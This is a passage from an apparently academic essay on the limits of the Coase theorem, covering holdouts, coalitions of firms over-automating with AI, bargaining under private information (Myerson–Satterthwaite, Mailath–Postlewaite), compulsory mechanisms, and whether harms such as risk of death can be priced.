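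In the usual form of this tax, the owner must also sell to anyone who offers the declared price, which discourages her from declaring too little. Raising that price by $1 increases her tax by $1 times the tax rate, and earns her $1 more if a buyer comes. Near her true value, the expected gain equals the added tax only when the tax rate equals the probability of a sale. With a 2 percent tax, for example, she does best to declare her true value if the yearly chance of a sale is also 2 percent. She does better to understate her value if the chance is lower, and to overstate it if the chance is higher.

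Holdouts arise when a sale is likely. Suppose an owner knows that a developer needs her plot and raises her declared value from 8 to 18. With a 2 percent tax on declared value, she pays an extra 0.2 a year and stands to gain 10 from the sale. The extra tax would take fifty years to use up that gain. The tax does restrain people who overstate for years without expecting a buyer, but a rate high enough to restrain an owner who expects one soon would fall heavily on everyone else. It also charges more to people who are sincerely attached to what they have. Applied to clean air, it would make the family of the asthmatic child pay more than its neighbours because fumes harm that family more.

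The duty to sell is mainly what prevents holdouts. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, it replaces a property rule with something close to a liability rule, in which the owner sets the damages in advance. That may be a sensible reform, but a legislature would have to impose it, since an owner with a valuable veto will not accept it voluntarily. A legislature would also have to impose another of Krier's proposals, that a coalition which vetoes a project should reimburse everyone who would have gained from it. Under that rule, an owner who values her plot at 30 would have to pay to keep it.

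### When only some firms join

Competing firms can face the same problem as the ten victims. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, modelled firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm saves on wages, but the workers it lays off spend less, which lowers the revenue of every firm in the sector. With *N* identical firms, a firm that automates keeps the whole saving and bears only 1/*N* of the lost demand. Every firm therefore automates more than is good for the firms as a group.

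Bargaining between a firm and its own workers does not reach this problem, even if each worker has an AI agent to negotiate severance pay, because most of the loss falls on rival firms that are not at the table. So Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas considered an agreement among *M* of the *N* firms to choose the automation rate that is best for the members jointly. The members still automate too much, by

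ℓ(1 − *M*/*N*) / *k*

where ℓ is the demand lost for each automated task and *k* measures how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. The excess disappears only if every firm joins. With seven of ten firms, it is 0.3ℓ/*k* for each member and remains at 0.9ℓ/*k* for the three outsiders, so the average falls from 0.9 to 0.48.

The paper gives several reasons why the full coalition would not form. Members gain by cheating, rivals cannot observe how much a firm automates, and layoffs are hard to reverse. It concludes that the obstacle is incentives and that costless negotiation would not help. The point about cheating is a weaker objection to Coase than it looks, because he assumed that courts enforce contracts. If firms could verify one another's automation and sue over violations, cheating would no longer be profitable.

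Enforcing a contract would still not make any firm sign it. When Dixit and Olson's participation stage is added to the same model, each member of a coalition of *M* firms gains (*M* − 1)²/2, in a common unit, compared with having no agreement. A member that leaves gains (*M* − 1)(*M* − 2) if the others stay. In a coalition of ten, these gains are 40.5 and 72, and a member is better off leaving any coalition of more than three. A contract enforced perfectly against its signatories would therefore keep only about three firms out of ten.

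These results depend on strong assumptions. The firms are identical and choose once, and in the basic model wages are fixed and owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relaxed some of these assumptions and found that over-automation usually persisted, but nobody has shown that actual firms lose as much demand from layoffs as in the model. The formula also describes a harm that shrinks smoothly as more firms join an agreement, so an agreement among seven firms does some good. But if any one firm could cause a catastrophe, the restraint of those seven may protect nobody while the three outsiders carry on, and the same is true of coalitions of states.

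## Private information about what a harm is worth

Suppose a factory has only one neighbour, a laundry, so there is no group in which anyone could hold out or free-ride. The factory has the right to emit smoke, negotiating costs nothing, and a court will enforce whatever the two sides sign. A deal can still fail because each side knows its own gain or loss from the smoke but can only guess the other's.

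If clean air is worth 80 to the laundry and stopping the smoke would cost the factory 60, they should make a deal. The laundry could offer the full 80, which the factory would accept whenever a deal is worth making, but the laundry would then gain nothing. It does better to offer less and accept some risk of refusal. If it offers 55, the factory refuses and the smoke continues, although both sides would have gained from a price of 70. The factory likewise has a reason to claim that stopping would cost it 75. *The Invisible Hand and Externalities* (Maskin, 1994) describes the same shading of offers between a beekeeper and the apple-grower whose trees her bees pollinate.

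### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can solve this problem in general. Their theorem has these premises:

- One seller owns one indivisible object that one buyer may want. Here the factory owns the right to emit smoke, and either sells it or keeps it.
- Each side knows its own value. It knows only the range of the other side's value and the odds of each figure within it, and its own value gives no clue to the other's.
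- Every figure in each range is possible and the two ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure beforehand that a deal is worth making.
- Both sides are indifferent to risk, and an extra pound is worth the same to them however rich they are.
- The procedure is incentive-compatible, which means that each side does best by reporting its true value if it expects the other to do the same.
- The procedure meets the participation constraint. Once a side knows its own value, it never expects to lose by taking part.
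- No outsider puts in money.

Under these premises, no procedure transfers the object in every case where the buyer values it more and in no other case.

Dropping the premise about honest reports makes no difference, even though real bargainers bluff. Suppose both sides bluff as well as they can in some bargaining game. A broker could instead ask each side in confidence for its true value, work out how each would have bluffed, and carry out the outcome those bluffs would have produced. Neither side would gain by lying to the broker, because the broker already bluffs on its behalf. Economists call this the revelation principle: every bargaining game has an honest version with the same results. So a proof about honest procedures also covers procedures with bluffing, including any that software completes in a millisecond.

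Getting both sides to report truthfully can require outside money. One way is to charge the laundry only the factory's cost and pay the factory the laundry's full value. Neither side's report then affects its own price, so neither has a reason to lie. But if the laundry's value is 80 and the factory's cost is 60, the laundry pays 60, the factory receives 80, and someone else has to supply the missing 20. When the value and the cost have the same range, the average shortfall equals the expected gain from trade, and the theorem shows that no efficient voluntary procedure can have a smaller average shortfall.

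The premise that the ranges overlap matters in practice. If everyone knows that the smoke costs the laundry at least 100 and saves the factory at most 60, the laundry can pay the factory a fixed price of 80 to stop, and neither has to reveal its exact value. A fixed price can also work when the ranges overlap but contain gaps. In one of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. If every value in between has even a small chance of occurring, the impossibility result applies again.

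### How much the best bargain loses

Let the laundry's value *v* and the factory's cost *c* each be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the factory stopped whenever *v* was greater than *c*, it would stop half the time. The average gain would be 1/3 when it stopped and 1/6 over all cases.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that under any voluntary procedure in this example, the average gap between *v* and *c* in completed deals must be at least 1/2. Some deals with small gains therefore have to fail. The best procedure stops the smoke only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. A gap of size *g* has probability density 1 − *g*, so the expected gain is

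∫ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g*, taken from 1/4 to 1, = 9/64

The two sides gain about 0.141, compared with a possible 0.167. About 44 percent of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the two sides lose only 16 percent of the possible gain.

One way to achieve this result is for both sides to name a price at the same moment and, if the laundry's price is higher, trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium the laundry bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the factory asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. With *v* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.4, the laundry bids 0.48 and the factory asks for 0.52, so the smoke continues even though stopping it would create a gain of 0.2. No other voluntary procedure has a higher expected gain in this example, however skilled the negotiators are.

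There is some evidence that people behave this way. *An experimental study of the effect of private information in the Coase theorem* (McKelvey and Page, 2000) found significantly more inefficiency in a two-person bargaining game when the players had private information than when they had complete information. Hoffman and Spitzer's groups did much better with hidden payments, but their students tended to share generously. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of Danish farmers who hold the right to pollute and waterworks that can pay them to pollute less. That study found that Coase's result did not hold, and attributed much of the failure to strategic behaviour and unequal information.

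### Large groups

In a large group, private information about values can prevent almost all agreement. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that must be unanimous, where each person privately knows what a yes is worth to them and these values are independent. They proved that, under "very mild conditions", the probability that the group says yes when it is efficient to do so goes to zero as the group grows.

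As *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) notes, these conditions concern the cost per head and the distribution of values. In the simplest version, everyone's value comes from the same range with the same odds. The chance of agreement then goes to zero if:

- every person can veto the deal;
- values are private and independent;
- no outsider contributes money;
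- the cost per head stays above the lowest value that anyone might have, by a margin that doesn't shrink as the group grows.

Suppose the factory will stop its smoke if it is paid 10 per resident, and each resident's value for clean air is equally likely to lie anywhere between 5 and 25. The average value is 15, which is more than the price. In a large group, one resident's report hardly affects whether the deal goes through, but it can affect her own bill. To give her no reason to understate her value, the procedure has to charge her about as much as it would charge someone with a value of 5. That person would refuse to pay more than 5, so the procedure raises only about 5 of the 10 needed per resident. With ten residents, stopping the smoke is worth the cost more than 99 percent of the time, but the best voluntary procedure stops it only about 21 percent of the time, and with a hundred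 residents less than once in 10,000 times.

The same problem arises if the residents hold the right to clean air and the factory must buy their consent. Each resident then does best to claim the greatest harm that smoke could cause anyone. If the harm ranges from 5 to 25 and emitting smoke is worth 20 per resident to the factory, the deal should usually go ahead, but the factory would have to pay each resident about 25, which is more than the smoke is worth to it. Krier's factory with 10,000 residents faces this problem if all of them must consent, however quickly their agents can assemble.

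Mailath and Postlewaite also gave an example in which everyone knows that agreement is efficient, yet the probability of agreement still goes to zero as the number of parties grows. A fixed price that solves the problem for two parties may therefore fail for a large group.

The condition about cost per head excludes some important cases. Suppose a single filter costing 100 cleans the air for everyone, and thirty residents split the cost at about 3.3 each. If that share is below the lowest value any of them might place on clean air, nobody has a reason to veto the plan. Hellwig (2003) found in *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants* that when costs and benefits do not depend on the number of participants, voluntary provision approaches the efficient level in large groups, as long as that level is bounded. Hidden values are therefore a much greater obstacle when each additional victim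 raises the total cost.

Assuming independent values may seem too strong, since neighbours often know a lot about one another. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, allowed a person's value to be closely related to those of near neighbours and almost unrelated to those of people farther away. They required the procedure to be anonymous, so it could use the number of people who reported each value but not their identities. In large groups, the outcome then stops depending on what people want. Either almost nothing changes, or the change involves coercion and violates some people's rights.

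A procedure that isn't anonymous could in theory do better by making each person's payment depend on what particular neighbours report. Lehrer and Neeman thought this impractical, partly because it would require tracking every person's position relative to every other. Cheap computing weakens that objection. But the designer would also need to know how each person's preferences relate to his beliefs about each neighbour, which more computing power does not provide.

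### What follows for Coase

Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, argued that the theorem is important only if efficient negotiation is likely, and hidden values can make it unlikely. Whether hidden values refute the theorem or fall outside it depends on how one defines transaction costs. Medema (2020) formulates a version for rational agents with zero transaction costs and considers it valid as a matter of economic logic. Segal and Whinston (2013), in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, treat unequal information as a source of transaction costs, which would put the laundry and the factory outside Medema's version. On either definition, the costs that AI agents can reduce are already zero in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model.

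Maskin replied to Farrell that the real source of the inefficiency is monopoly power. With many beekeepers and many apple-growers, and bees that go only where their keeper sends them, no individual can gain much by shading an offer. A market price then gives a nearly efficient result even though everyone's values remain private. This is correct, but the laundry has only one factory to deal with. Maskin thought it was not evident that externalities involve more monopoly power than ordinary goods do, but it usually is evident for local pollution.

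Maskin also considered bees that nobody can control, which benefit every grower whether or not he pays. In that case, he wanted the government to let beekeepers charge growers who hadn't signed a contract the same rate as those who had, so even this fairly free-market solution compels some people to pay.

### What compulsion buys

In 1979, Kenneth Arrow and, separately, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published a procedure that is efficient and balances its budget if nobody can opt out. Each person's payment reflects the average effect of his report on everyone else. The money goes to the other participants, so no outsider has to cover a shortfall.

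For the laundry and the factory, the procedure can work as follows. The factory stops whenever *v* is greater than *c*. Whether or not it stops, the laundry pays it

1/4 + (*v*² − *c*²)/2

and if this figure is negative, the factory pays the laundry instead. Suppose the laundry reports *r* when its true value is *v*. The factory then stops with probability *r*, so the laundry expects a benefit of *vr*. The only part of the payment that its report affects is *r*²/2. The difference, *vr* − *r*²/2, is largest when *r* = *v*, so the laundry does best by being honest. The same reasoning applies to the factory, and together they obtain the full expected gain of 1/6.

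However, some participants expect to lose. A laundry that doesn't mind smoke at all pays 1/12 on average and gets nothing in return. Laundries with values below about 0.41 and factories with costs above about 0.59 would opt out if they could. Changing the 1/4 in the formula would only shift losses from one side to the other. Myerson and Satterthwaite noted this drawback, and Maskin acknowledged it when he described the procedure as a possible government remedy for Farrell's problem.

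A liability rule, which is a cruder kind of compulsion, also does fairly well. Suppose it lets the laundry stop the smoke by paying 1/2, the factory's average cost. The laundry does this whenever *v* is above 1/2, which happens half the time, and clean air is then worth 3/4 to it on average. The expected gain is half of 3/4 − 1/2, or 1/8. Segal and Whinston found that in this uniform example, the best price for a liability rule is the other side's average loss, whether or not the parties can bargain afterwards.

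| Procedure | When the factory stops | Expected gain | Who expects to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best voluntary bargain | *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4 | 9/64 (84% of the maximum) | Nobody |
| Court-set price of 1/2, no bargaining | *v* is above 1/2 | 1/8 (75%) | Factories with costs above 1/2 |
| Compulsory procedure | *v* exceeds *c* | 1/6 (100%) | Laundries with low values, factories with high costs |

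With only two parties, then, compulsion adds at most 16 percent of the possible gain, which may not justify overriding anyone's consent. In a large group, there may be no remedy without compulsion. If a city taxes the residents in the earlier example 10 each and pays the factory to stop, the residents gain 5 each on average, but the quarter who value clean air at less than 10 lose.

People might also consent to the procedure in advance. Before either side learns its own value, each expects to gain 1/12, so both would sign a contract that later binds them to take part. The state would then only need to enforce the contract. The oil firms on federal land that agreed to share revenue before anyone drilled did something similar. Maskin likewise argued for judging outcomes by their average because people sometimes cause harm and sometimes suffer it. But a family with an asthmatic child already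 knows that it minds smoke more than most people, and the factory's owner knows that the laundry will never pollute the factory.

The compulsory procedure also requires someone to know how likely each value is. The squares in the formula are correct only because every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and with other odds the same formula would reward people for lying.

### Splitting the right at the start

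Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer showed in 1987 that efficient voluntary bargaining is possible if ownership is initially more evenly divided. Their result drops the assumption that one side owns the whole object. A sole owner always wants to exaggerate the object's value, but an owner of half doesn't know whether it will end up buying or selling, so exaggerating could cost it money.

Suppose the factory may emit smoke on half the days of the year, and the laundry has a right to clean air on the others. They report their values, and the side with the higher value takes all the days and pays the other half the difference between the squares of the two values. Compared with keeping its own half, a side with value *x* expects to gain

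*x*²/2 − *x*/2 + 1/6

This is smallest at *x* = 1/2, where it is still 1/24. Nobody wants to opt out, the right always goes to the side that values it more, and no outsider has to contribute.

Someone has to divide the right before the bargaining starts, which means taking half of it from the factory if the factory already holds it all. The right must also be divisible. A legislature can split days of smoke or tonnes of emissions, but it is harder to define half a right to be free from the risk of an explosion. A compromise between the two sides' claims is also not always better than giving everything to one of them. Segal and Whinston found that a liability rule with a price close to 0 or 1 does worse than outright ownership.

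Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the premise about risk and wealth and show that two parties with private information can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. They claim that realistic levels are enough. This is a good reason not to assume that hidden values prevent every deal between two neighbours. The result does not help a town of 10,000, and even two neighbours would need a procedure suited to their attitudes to risk.

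### Proving what a harm is worth

When each side can verify what the other discloses, the assumption that each knows only the odds of the other's value no longer holds. A factory with a very high cost of stopping would open its books to justify a higher price. The laundry would then assume that a factory with closed books has a lower cost, so the factory with the next-highest cost would open its books too. This continues until closed books are a sign of a low cost.

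Disclosure works only if the proof exists, the other side knows it exists, and its owner cannot show only the favourable part. An auditor can check the price of a filter or a fuel bill, but nobody can audit what a spoiled afternoon is worth to a household, so disclosure is more likely to reveal the factory's costs than its victims' losses. A law forcing the factory to disclose its accounts could help, although that is another form of compulsion.

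An AI agent could prove what its instructions are, but not that they reflect its user's true valuation. It could run on hardware that certifies its code and instructions, or use a cryptographic proof to show that its price limit is above 70 without revealing the limit. But if the laundry's owner knows that his agent will reveal its limit, he can set the limit at 65 instead of 80, and the agent will then prove a false value. Writing the instructions is therefore part of the bargaining game, and the revelation principle applies to it as well.

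An agent's proof would be more useful if the agent took its values from something its principal could not manipulate. Krier's agents, which learn people's preferences over time, come closer to this than agents that follow a stated limit. Medical records or sleep data might show how badly smoke affects a resident. But before he knew what was at stake, the principal would have to give up the power to edit or replace the agent, and someone would have to verify that he had done so. He could also change his behaviour once he knew what the data were for. Residents would need to entrust intimate records to the verifier, and even perfect health records would not show how much money they would accept for a worse night's sleep.

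Scheid and colleagues drop a different assumption, that each side knows its own value and bargains strategically. In their model, an upstream firm pollutes and a downstream firm pays it to pollute less, and over many rounds both learn what their choices are worth. The upstream firm follows a no-regret rule, so its average shortfall from the best choice available in each round shrinks towards zero. The downstream firm can then find payments that also bring the average welfare loss towards zero.

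This works because the upstream firm does not keep refusing good offers to get better ones. A factory could give its agent the same rule, but it might earn more from an agent that bluffed. The laundry could demand proof of the rule before paying anything, but its threat to walk away is weak when walking away means more smoke.

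## Harms that payment cannot make good

The laundry and the factory each had a price, even if they kept it secret. Suppose instead that the smoke could kill a neighbour's child, and the neighbour refuses every offer. People often explain such a refusal by saying that nobody can put a price on a life. That phrase can mean three things. The first is that no sum would leave her as well off as before. The second is that some sum would, but the law should forbid her to take it. The third is that money and a child's life have no common measure, so the question "how much?" has no correct answer.

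These claims have different consequences for bargaining. If no sum would compensate her, there is no zone of agreement, meaning no price that both sides would accept, and a right to refuse is all the protection she needs. If some sum would compensate her, she may well sign, and only a prohibition can stop her. If money and safety have no common measure, she can still choose between them when she has to, but a court setting damages or an AI agent naming her price has no basis for calculating a figure.

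### Paying to avoid a harm and being paid to bear it

*Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory* contrasts a robber who threatens to kill a man with a benefactor who offers to buy the man's life. The robber can get at most everything the man owns, because the man's wealth limits his willingness to pay. His wealth does not limit his willingness to accept, so the benefactor may find that no fortune is enough.

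For small things, the least a person would accept to give something up should be close to the most they would pay to get it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) tested this in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*. They gave coffee mugs, which cost $6 at the campus shop, to half of a class of 44 students and let the class trade. The mugs were assigned by chance, so about 11 of the 22 should have changed hands. In four rounds, the students traded 4, 1, 2 and 2 mugs. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75. The same students had just traded tokens with a fixed cash value almost exactly as theory predicts, so they understood how the market worked.

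In a later version, a third group could choose between receiving a mug and receiving money. Their median valuation was $3.12, against $7.12 for owners and $2.87 for buyers. Choosers and owners would both go home with either a mug or cash, so differences in wealth cannot explain the gap between them. Kahneman and his co-authors attributed it to the endowment effect, in which people feel giving something up as a loss and weigh losses more heavily than gains.

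Later experiments suggest that part of the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept comes from inexperience. Plott and Zeiler (2005) eliminated it for mugs by giving people training, practice and anonymity. Shogren and colleagues (1994) found that it closed over repeated auctions of ordinary goods such as sweets, but persisted when people were buying or selling a risk of food poisoning. Hanemann (1991) had given a reason to expect this that doesn't depend on a psychological quirk. Money can replace a mug but not a person's health. The fewer substitutes money can buy, the further the two valuations can diverge, and in the extreme case willingness to accept has no limit.

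Krier leaves open whether agents should correct their users' endowment effects or represent them faithfully. The answer should depend on why a user demands more to give something up than they would pay to get it. If an agent treated the high price a family asks for breathing diesel fumes as the same mistake as overvaluing a mug they own, it would accept too little money for the harm to their health.

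### The value of a statistical life

People accept small risks of death for money, as when they take dangerous jobs for higher wages or buy cars without the best brakes. Economists use such choices to estimate the value of a statistical life, which is the payment people require for a small risk divided by the size of the risk. If the figure is $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk has a price of $10. A million people who each accept that risk receive $10 million between them, and on average one of them dies, although none of them agreed to certain death for $10 million.

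Multiplying the figure by a large risk gives the wrong answer. Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, use a simple model in which a person values each extra dollar equally while she is alive and not at all once she is dead. Suppose she has wealth *w* and would otherwise be sure to survive. To accept a probability *x* of death, she needs a payment *C* that satisfies

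(1 − *x*)(*w* + *C*) = *w*, which gives *C* = *xw*/(1 − *x*)

With *w* set at $10 million, the model gives a value of a statistical life of $10 million:

| Probability of death | $10 million times the probability | Payment she requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | $10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $10,010 |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $1.11 million |
| 1 in 2 | $5 million | $10 million |
| 9 in 10 | $9 million | $90 million |
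| 99 in 100 | $9.9 million | $990 million |
| Certain | $10 million | No sum is enough |

The payment a person would require to accept a risk of death rises steeply as the risk grows, because she becomes less likely to live to spend the money. Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives...?*, describes money and survival as complementary goods, each worth less without the other.

The model overstates what money can do in one respect, because it assumes that the billionth dollar is as good as the first. If no amount of money could make her life more than twice as good as it is now, no payment would compensate her for a risk of death above one half. However, she may have heirs and so value money she leaves behind. *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time* (Feldman 1997) models someone who spends $25,000 on himself and also cares about what he leaves behind. If the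 statistical value of his life is $5 million, he would need another $67.5 million for his estate to be indifferent between living and dying. So the claim that no sum compensates for death is strictly true only of people who have no use for money after they die, although few polluters could pay $67.5 million per victim.

### Broome's sealed box

In the 1970s, the economist E. J. Mishan proposed a way for governments to count deaths in cost-benefit analysis. A government rarely knows whom a tunnel or a power station will kill, so Mishan would ask how much money each person exposed to the risk would accept to bear it, and add up the answers. Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, objected that this method puts a low price on deaths only because the victims don't know in advance that they will be the ones to die.

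Suppose a project will kill some people, and a computer has put their names in a sealed box. The project passes the compensation test while the box is shut, because everyone will accept a modest payment, but fails once someone opens it, because the people named will refuse every offer. Similarly, a government that wants to close the only clinic for a fatal disease, which only its own laboratory can diagnose, can compensate people cheaply if it doesn't tell them who is ill. The test can also favor a project that kills a thousand unknown people over one that kills a single known person. And if people ignore a risk as small as one in ten million, a project could kill five people at random in a country of fifty million and be recorded as having no cost.

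Broome concluded that a death should be valued *ex post*, when the effects are settled, and that the loss, measured in money, is infinite. This doesn't mean governments should abandon every project that kills someone. He compared money with roses. Perhaps no number of roses could compensate a person for a day of rain, but nobody would infer that a fine day is infinitely valuable. Roses are a poor measure of large losses, and money, though better, is still inadequate for death. A compensation test can show that a project harms nobody, but not whether a project that will kill someone is right or wrong.

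*Trying again to value a life* (Buchanan and Faith, 1979) and *Trying to value a life* (Jones-Lee, 1979) criticised Broome's paper in the same journal. The usual defence of Mishan's method is that people have to choose before they know the outcome, and a fair gamble doesn't become unfair because somebody loses. Judge Williams extended this defence to a whole system of decisions, arguing in an article on environmental risk that even a citizen disadvantaged by one class of risks will almost certainly gain from a system that weighs costs against benefits in general. Matthew Adler, who also supports cost-benefit analysis, answered that welfare depends on what actually happens to people, and that clearly not everyone ends up better off.

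Hammitt and Treich traced the paradox to adding up money. Suppose two people each have wealth of 100, and a project would give each of them 40 but expose them to an average risk of death of 1/4. If neither knows more than that, each needs 33.3 to accept the risk, so both agree. Now suppose a medical test shows that one of them, H, faces a risk of 1/2 and the other, L, faces none. H now needs 100, but he gets only 40 from the project and L can give him at most another 40, so they cannot reach a deal. Yet the expected number of deaths and the gains are the same as before, and the project still raises average welfare from 100 to 105 in the model's units.

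Linnerooth had reached a similar conclusion, accepting Mishan's method for small risks but not for large ones. Broome (2022) is more critical of the method. In *How to value a person's life*, he argues that the badness of a risk is proportional to its probability, while the payment people require for it is not, so the payment measures the wrong thing. He would account for fairness separately, because spreading a risk over 10,000 people is fairer than letting one person bear all of it.

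Broome's objection applies less to private bargaining than to the government's test, because the people at risk actually agree and receive the money. Someone who takes $10 for a one-in-a-million risk, knowing as much about it as the factory does, has no obvious complaint if she is unlucky. But if the factory has data showing that her lungs are unusually weak, it is in the same position as the government with the clinic. Telling her would be honest, but as H and L show, it can also prevent a deal. Better medical prediction would make this more common, because it would divide people who would all accept $10 into many who would need almost no payment and a few whom the factory could not compensate.

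### Nozick on fear and risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treated compensation as a question about rights. He imagined a boundary around each person that others may not cross without permission, and asked whether someone may cross it anyway if he pays full compensation afterwards. Allowing this would apply a liability rule to every such crossing, including assault.

He first objected that full compensation sets a price that leaves the victim exactly as well off as before, so the person who crosses the boundary keeps the whole gain. In the earlier example, smoke was worth 130 to the factory and cost the neighbours 100. A court would award the neighbours 100, but they might have bargained for 115.

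Nozick's more original objection was that compensating victims does nothing for people who fear an attack but are never attacked. Even if everyone knew that anyone who broke another person's arm had to compensate them in full, people would still dread having their arms broken. Those who escaped would receive nothing for their months of worry, and no single attacker would owe them anything, because the worry comes from the general practice of allowing such attacks. Nozick concluded that a society may prohibit acts that people would fear even if they were sure of compensation. Few people would fear having their car scratched if they were sure of full compensation, so requiring payment afterwards may be enough in that case.

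He did not want to prohibit every crossing without consent. For acts that people don't fear, he would allow payment afterwards when nobody can identify the other party in advance or when getting prior agreement would be more expensive. Risk was harder for him, because almost everything people do puts someone in slight danger, and a ban on all of it would stop ordinary life. He never fixed a probability at which a risk becomes a violation, but he argued that a society must sometimes compensate the people it restricts. If it forbids an epileptic to drive because he might have a seizure, it should compensate him for the disadvantage, but it owes no compensation to a man it stops from playing Russian roulette on a stranger.

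If agents could find all the neighbours and ask for their consent at almost no cost, the factory would lose its main excuse for acting first and paying later. It could also pay them in advance for their worry as well as the risk, which would answer the objection about fear. But it would need everyone's consent, so any neighbour could hold out for more money.

### Sales that the law might forbid

Calabresi and Melamed gave several reasons why the law might forbid a sale even when the seller is willing, which they called an inalienability rule. The sale may hurt third parties who cannot protect themselves by bargaining or suing, as when a landowner sells to a polluter and the many neighbours cannot organise to outbid the polluter. People may want to bind themselves against future temptation, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Others, such as children, may choose badly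 for themselves. A ban may also redistribute wealth, sometimes without anyone admitting it. For example, forbidding the sale of babies makes people who could have sold one poorer and benefits those who can obtain one free.

Calabresi and Melamed used the term "moralisms" for the harm people suffer from knowing what others do. If Taney sells himself into slavery or sells a kidney, Marshall may suffer simply from knowing about it, and nobody can measure that suffering in money objectively. This fits slavery into an economic framework, but it locates the harm in the onlooker instead of the enslaved person, and slavery would be no better if every onlooker were indifferent to it.

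The philosopher Debra Satz puts more weight on the relationship between the parties. In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), she asks whether a market exploits a desperate seller, whether the parties understand what they are agreeing to, and whether the market does extreme harm to individuals or to people's standing as equals in society. The residents of Cheshire, who could sue if talks failed, fare much better on these tests than a destitute family that accepts a toxic dump because it needs food this month. The family will probably also charge less. Broome points out that people in poor countries put a lower money figure on the same risk because money is worth more to them. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, he criticises the US Environmental Protection Agency for valuing lives by willingness to pay without adjusting for this.

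A ban alone leaves the family poor and without the money, which is a serious objection to it. Satz does not think every noxious market calls for a ban, and regulation or redistribution may do more for the seller. The case for prohibition is stronger when the harm is extreme or when allowing the sale makes it harder for others to refuse. If most residents of a district accept danger money, rents and wages may adjust until those who want to stay safe can no longer afford to.

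In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), Michael Sandel argues that payment can corrupt the thing it buys. He cites a 1993 survey in which Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village, whether they would accept a store for nuclear waste. About 51 percent said yes. When the question included a yearly payment to each resident, support fell to about 25 percent, and offering more money hardly raised it. In Sandel's view, the payment turned an appeal to civic duty into a bribe. Some respondents may instead have taken the money as a sign that the danger was greater than they had thought. Either way, a model with fixed prices on each side cannot explain why the offer reduced support.

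### Goods without a common measure

Suppose someone offers a resident $200,000 to leave the village where her family has always lived, and she doesn't think leaving with the money is either better or worse than staying. If the two options were exactly equal to her, another $100 should make her prefer to leave, but it doesn't. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurability. Another explanation is that she has a preference but hasn't yet worked out what it is.

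In this example a large enough offer, perhaps $2 million, might still persuade her, so incommensurability does not always rule out a deal. But it leaves a range of sums over which she has no exchange rate. An agent bargaining for her would have to use its own judgment to choose a figure within that range, however much it had learned about her.

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argues that people ought to value different things in different ways: a tool for its use, a stranger with respect, a child with love. A parent who quotes any price for a child has misunderstood what loving a child involves. Anderson also doubts that wages in dangerous jobs reveal what workers think their lives are worth. A miner may take the job because he has a family to feed and no better offer, without regarding the extra pay as a fair exchange for the danger.

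### The price implied by a refusal

Economists answer that parents who would never name a price for their child's life still buy the cheaper car. Governments do the same on a larger scale. If a council pays $2 million for a barrier that should prevent one death and rejects a $20 million one that would do the same, it has acted as though preventing a death were worth between $2 million and $20 million. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* makes the general point that safety decisions put at least an implicit dollar value on safety.

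The case for comparing lifesaving programmes by cost succeeds as an argument about budgets. Linnerooth cites a survey of 57 American programmes that found striking differences in cost per year of life saved. She also cites a 1963 calculation that the US Air Force was spending $9 million per death prevented on an ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber, when a tiny fraction of that would have prevented a death on the roads. Moving money from the expensive programmes to the cheap ones would save more people. An official who won't compare them because life is beyond price still chooses between them, and more people die as a result. Rescuing a trapped miner may justify some extra spending because it affirms a public commitment to life, but that reason does not apply to bomber capsules.

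The most a council will spend to prevent a death is not a price at which a factory may cause one. The victim took no part in the council's decision, and there may be no sum for which she would accept certain death. The values implied by several such decisions also do not always reflect one underlying rate. When someone chooses between options that have no common measure, the decision shows only what they chose, and they might reasonably have chosen differently. An economist can fairly insist that supporters of a ban count the harm it does. If some patients die waiting because selling kidneys is banned, those deaths count against the ban, but counting them does not put a price on a kidney.

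Implied prices can also mislead because they depend on what safety costs at the time. Condon, in *Is Climate Change an Externality?*, notes that the American Clean Air Act of 1970 told regulators to limit pollution to what was "requisite to protect the public health", not to an economically optimal level. Cleaner cars then seemed expensive enough to bankrupt the industry, so an economist could have calculated an enormous implied price for each life saved. Under threat of closure, the manufacturers developed the catalytic converter, and the cost became manageable. Condon concludes that it makes no sense to ask a regulator to weigh the costs, or an affected person to bargain, when the polluter controls which technologies exist. That goes too far for most local nuisances, where the price of a filter is common knowledge, and not every ban will lead to an invention. But a carmaker bargaining with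 a neighbour in 1970 would have had little reason to make cleaner cars cheaper as long as she would accept payment for the pollution.

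## Irreversible losses and losses of unknown size

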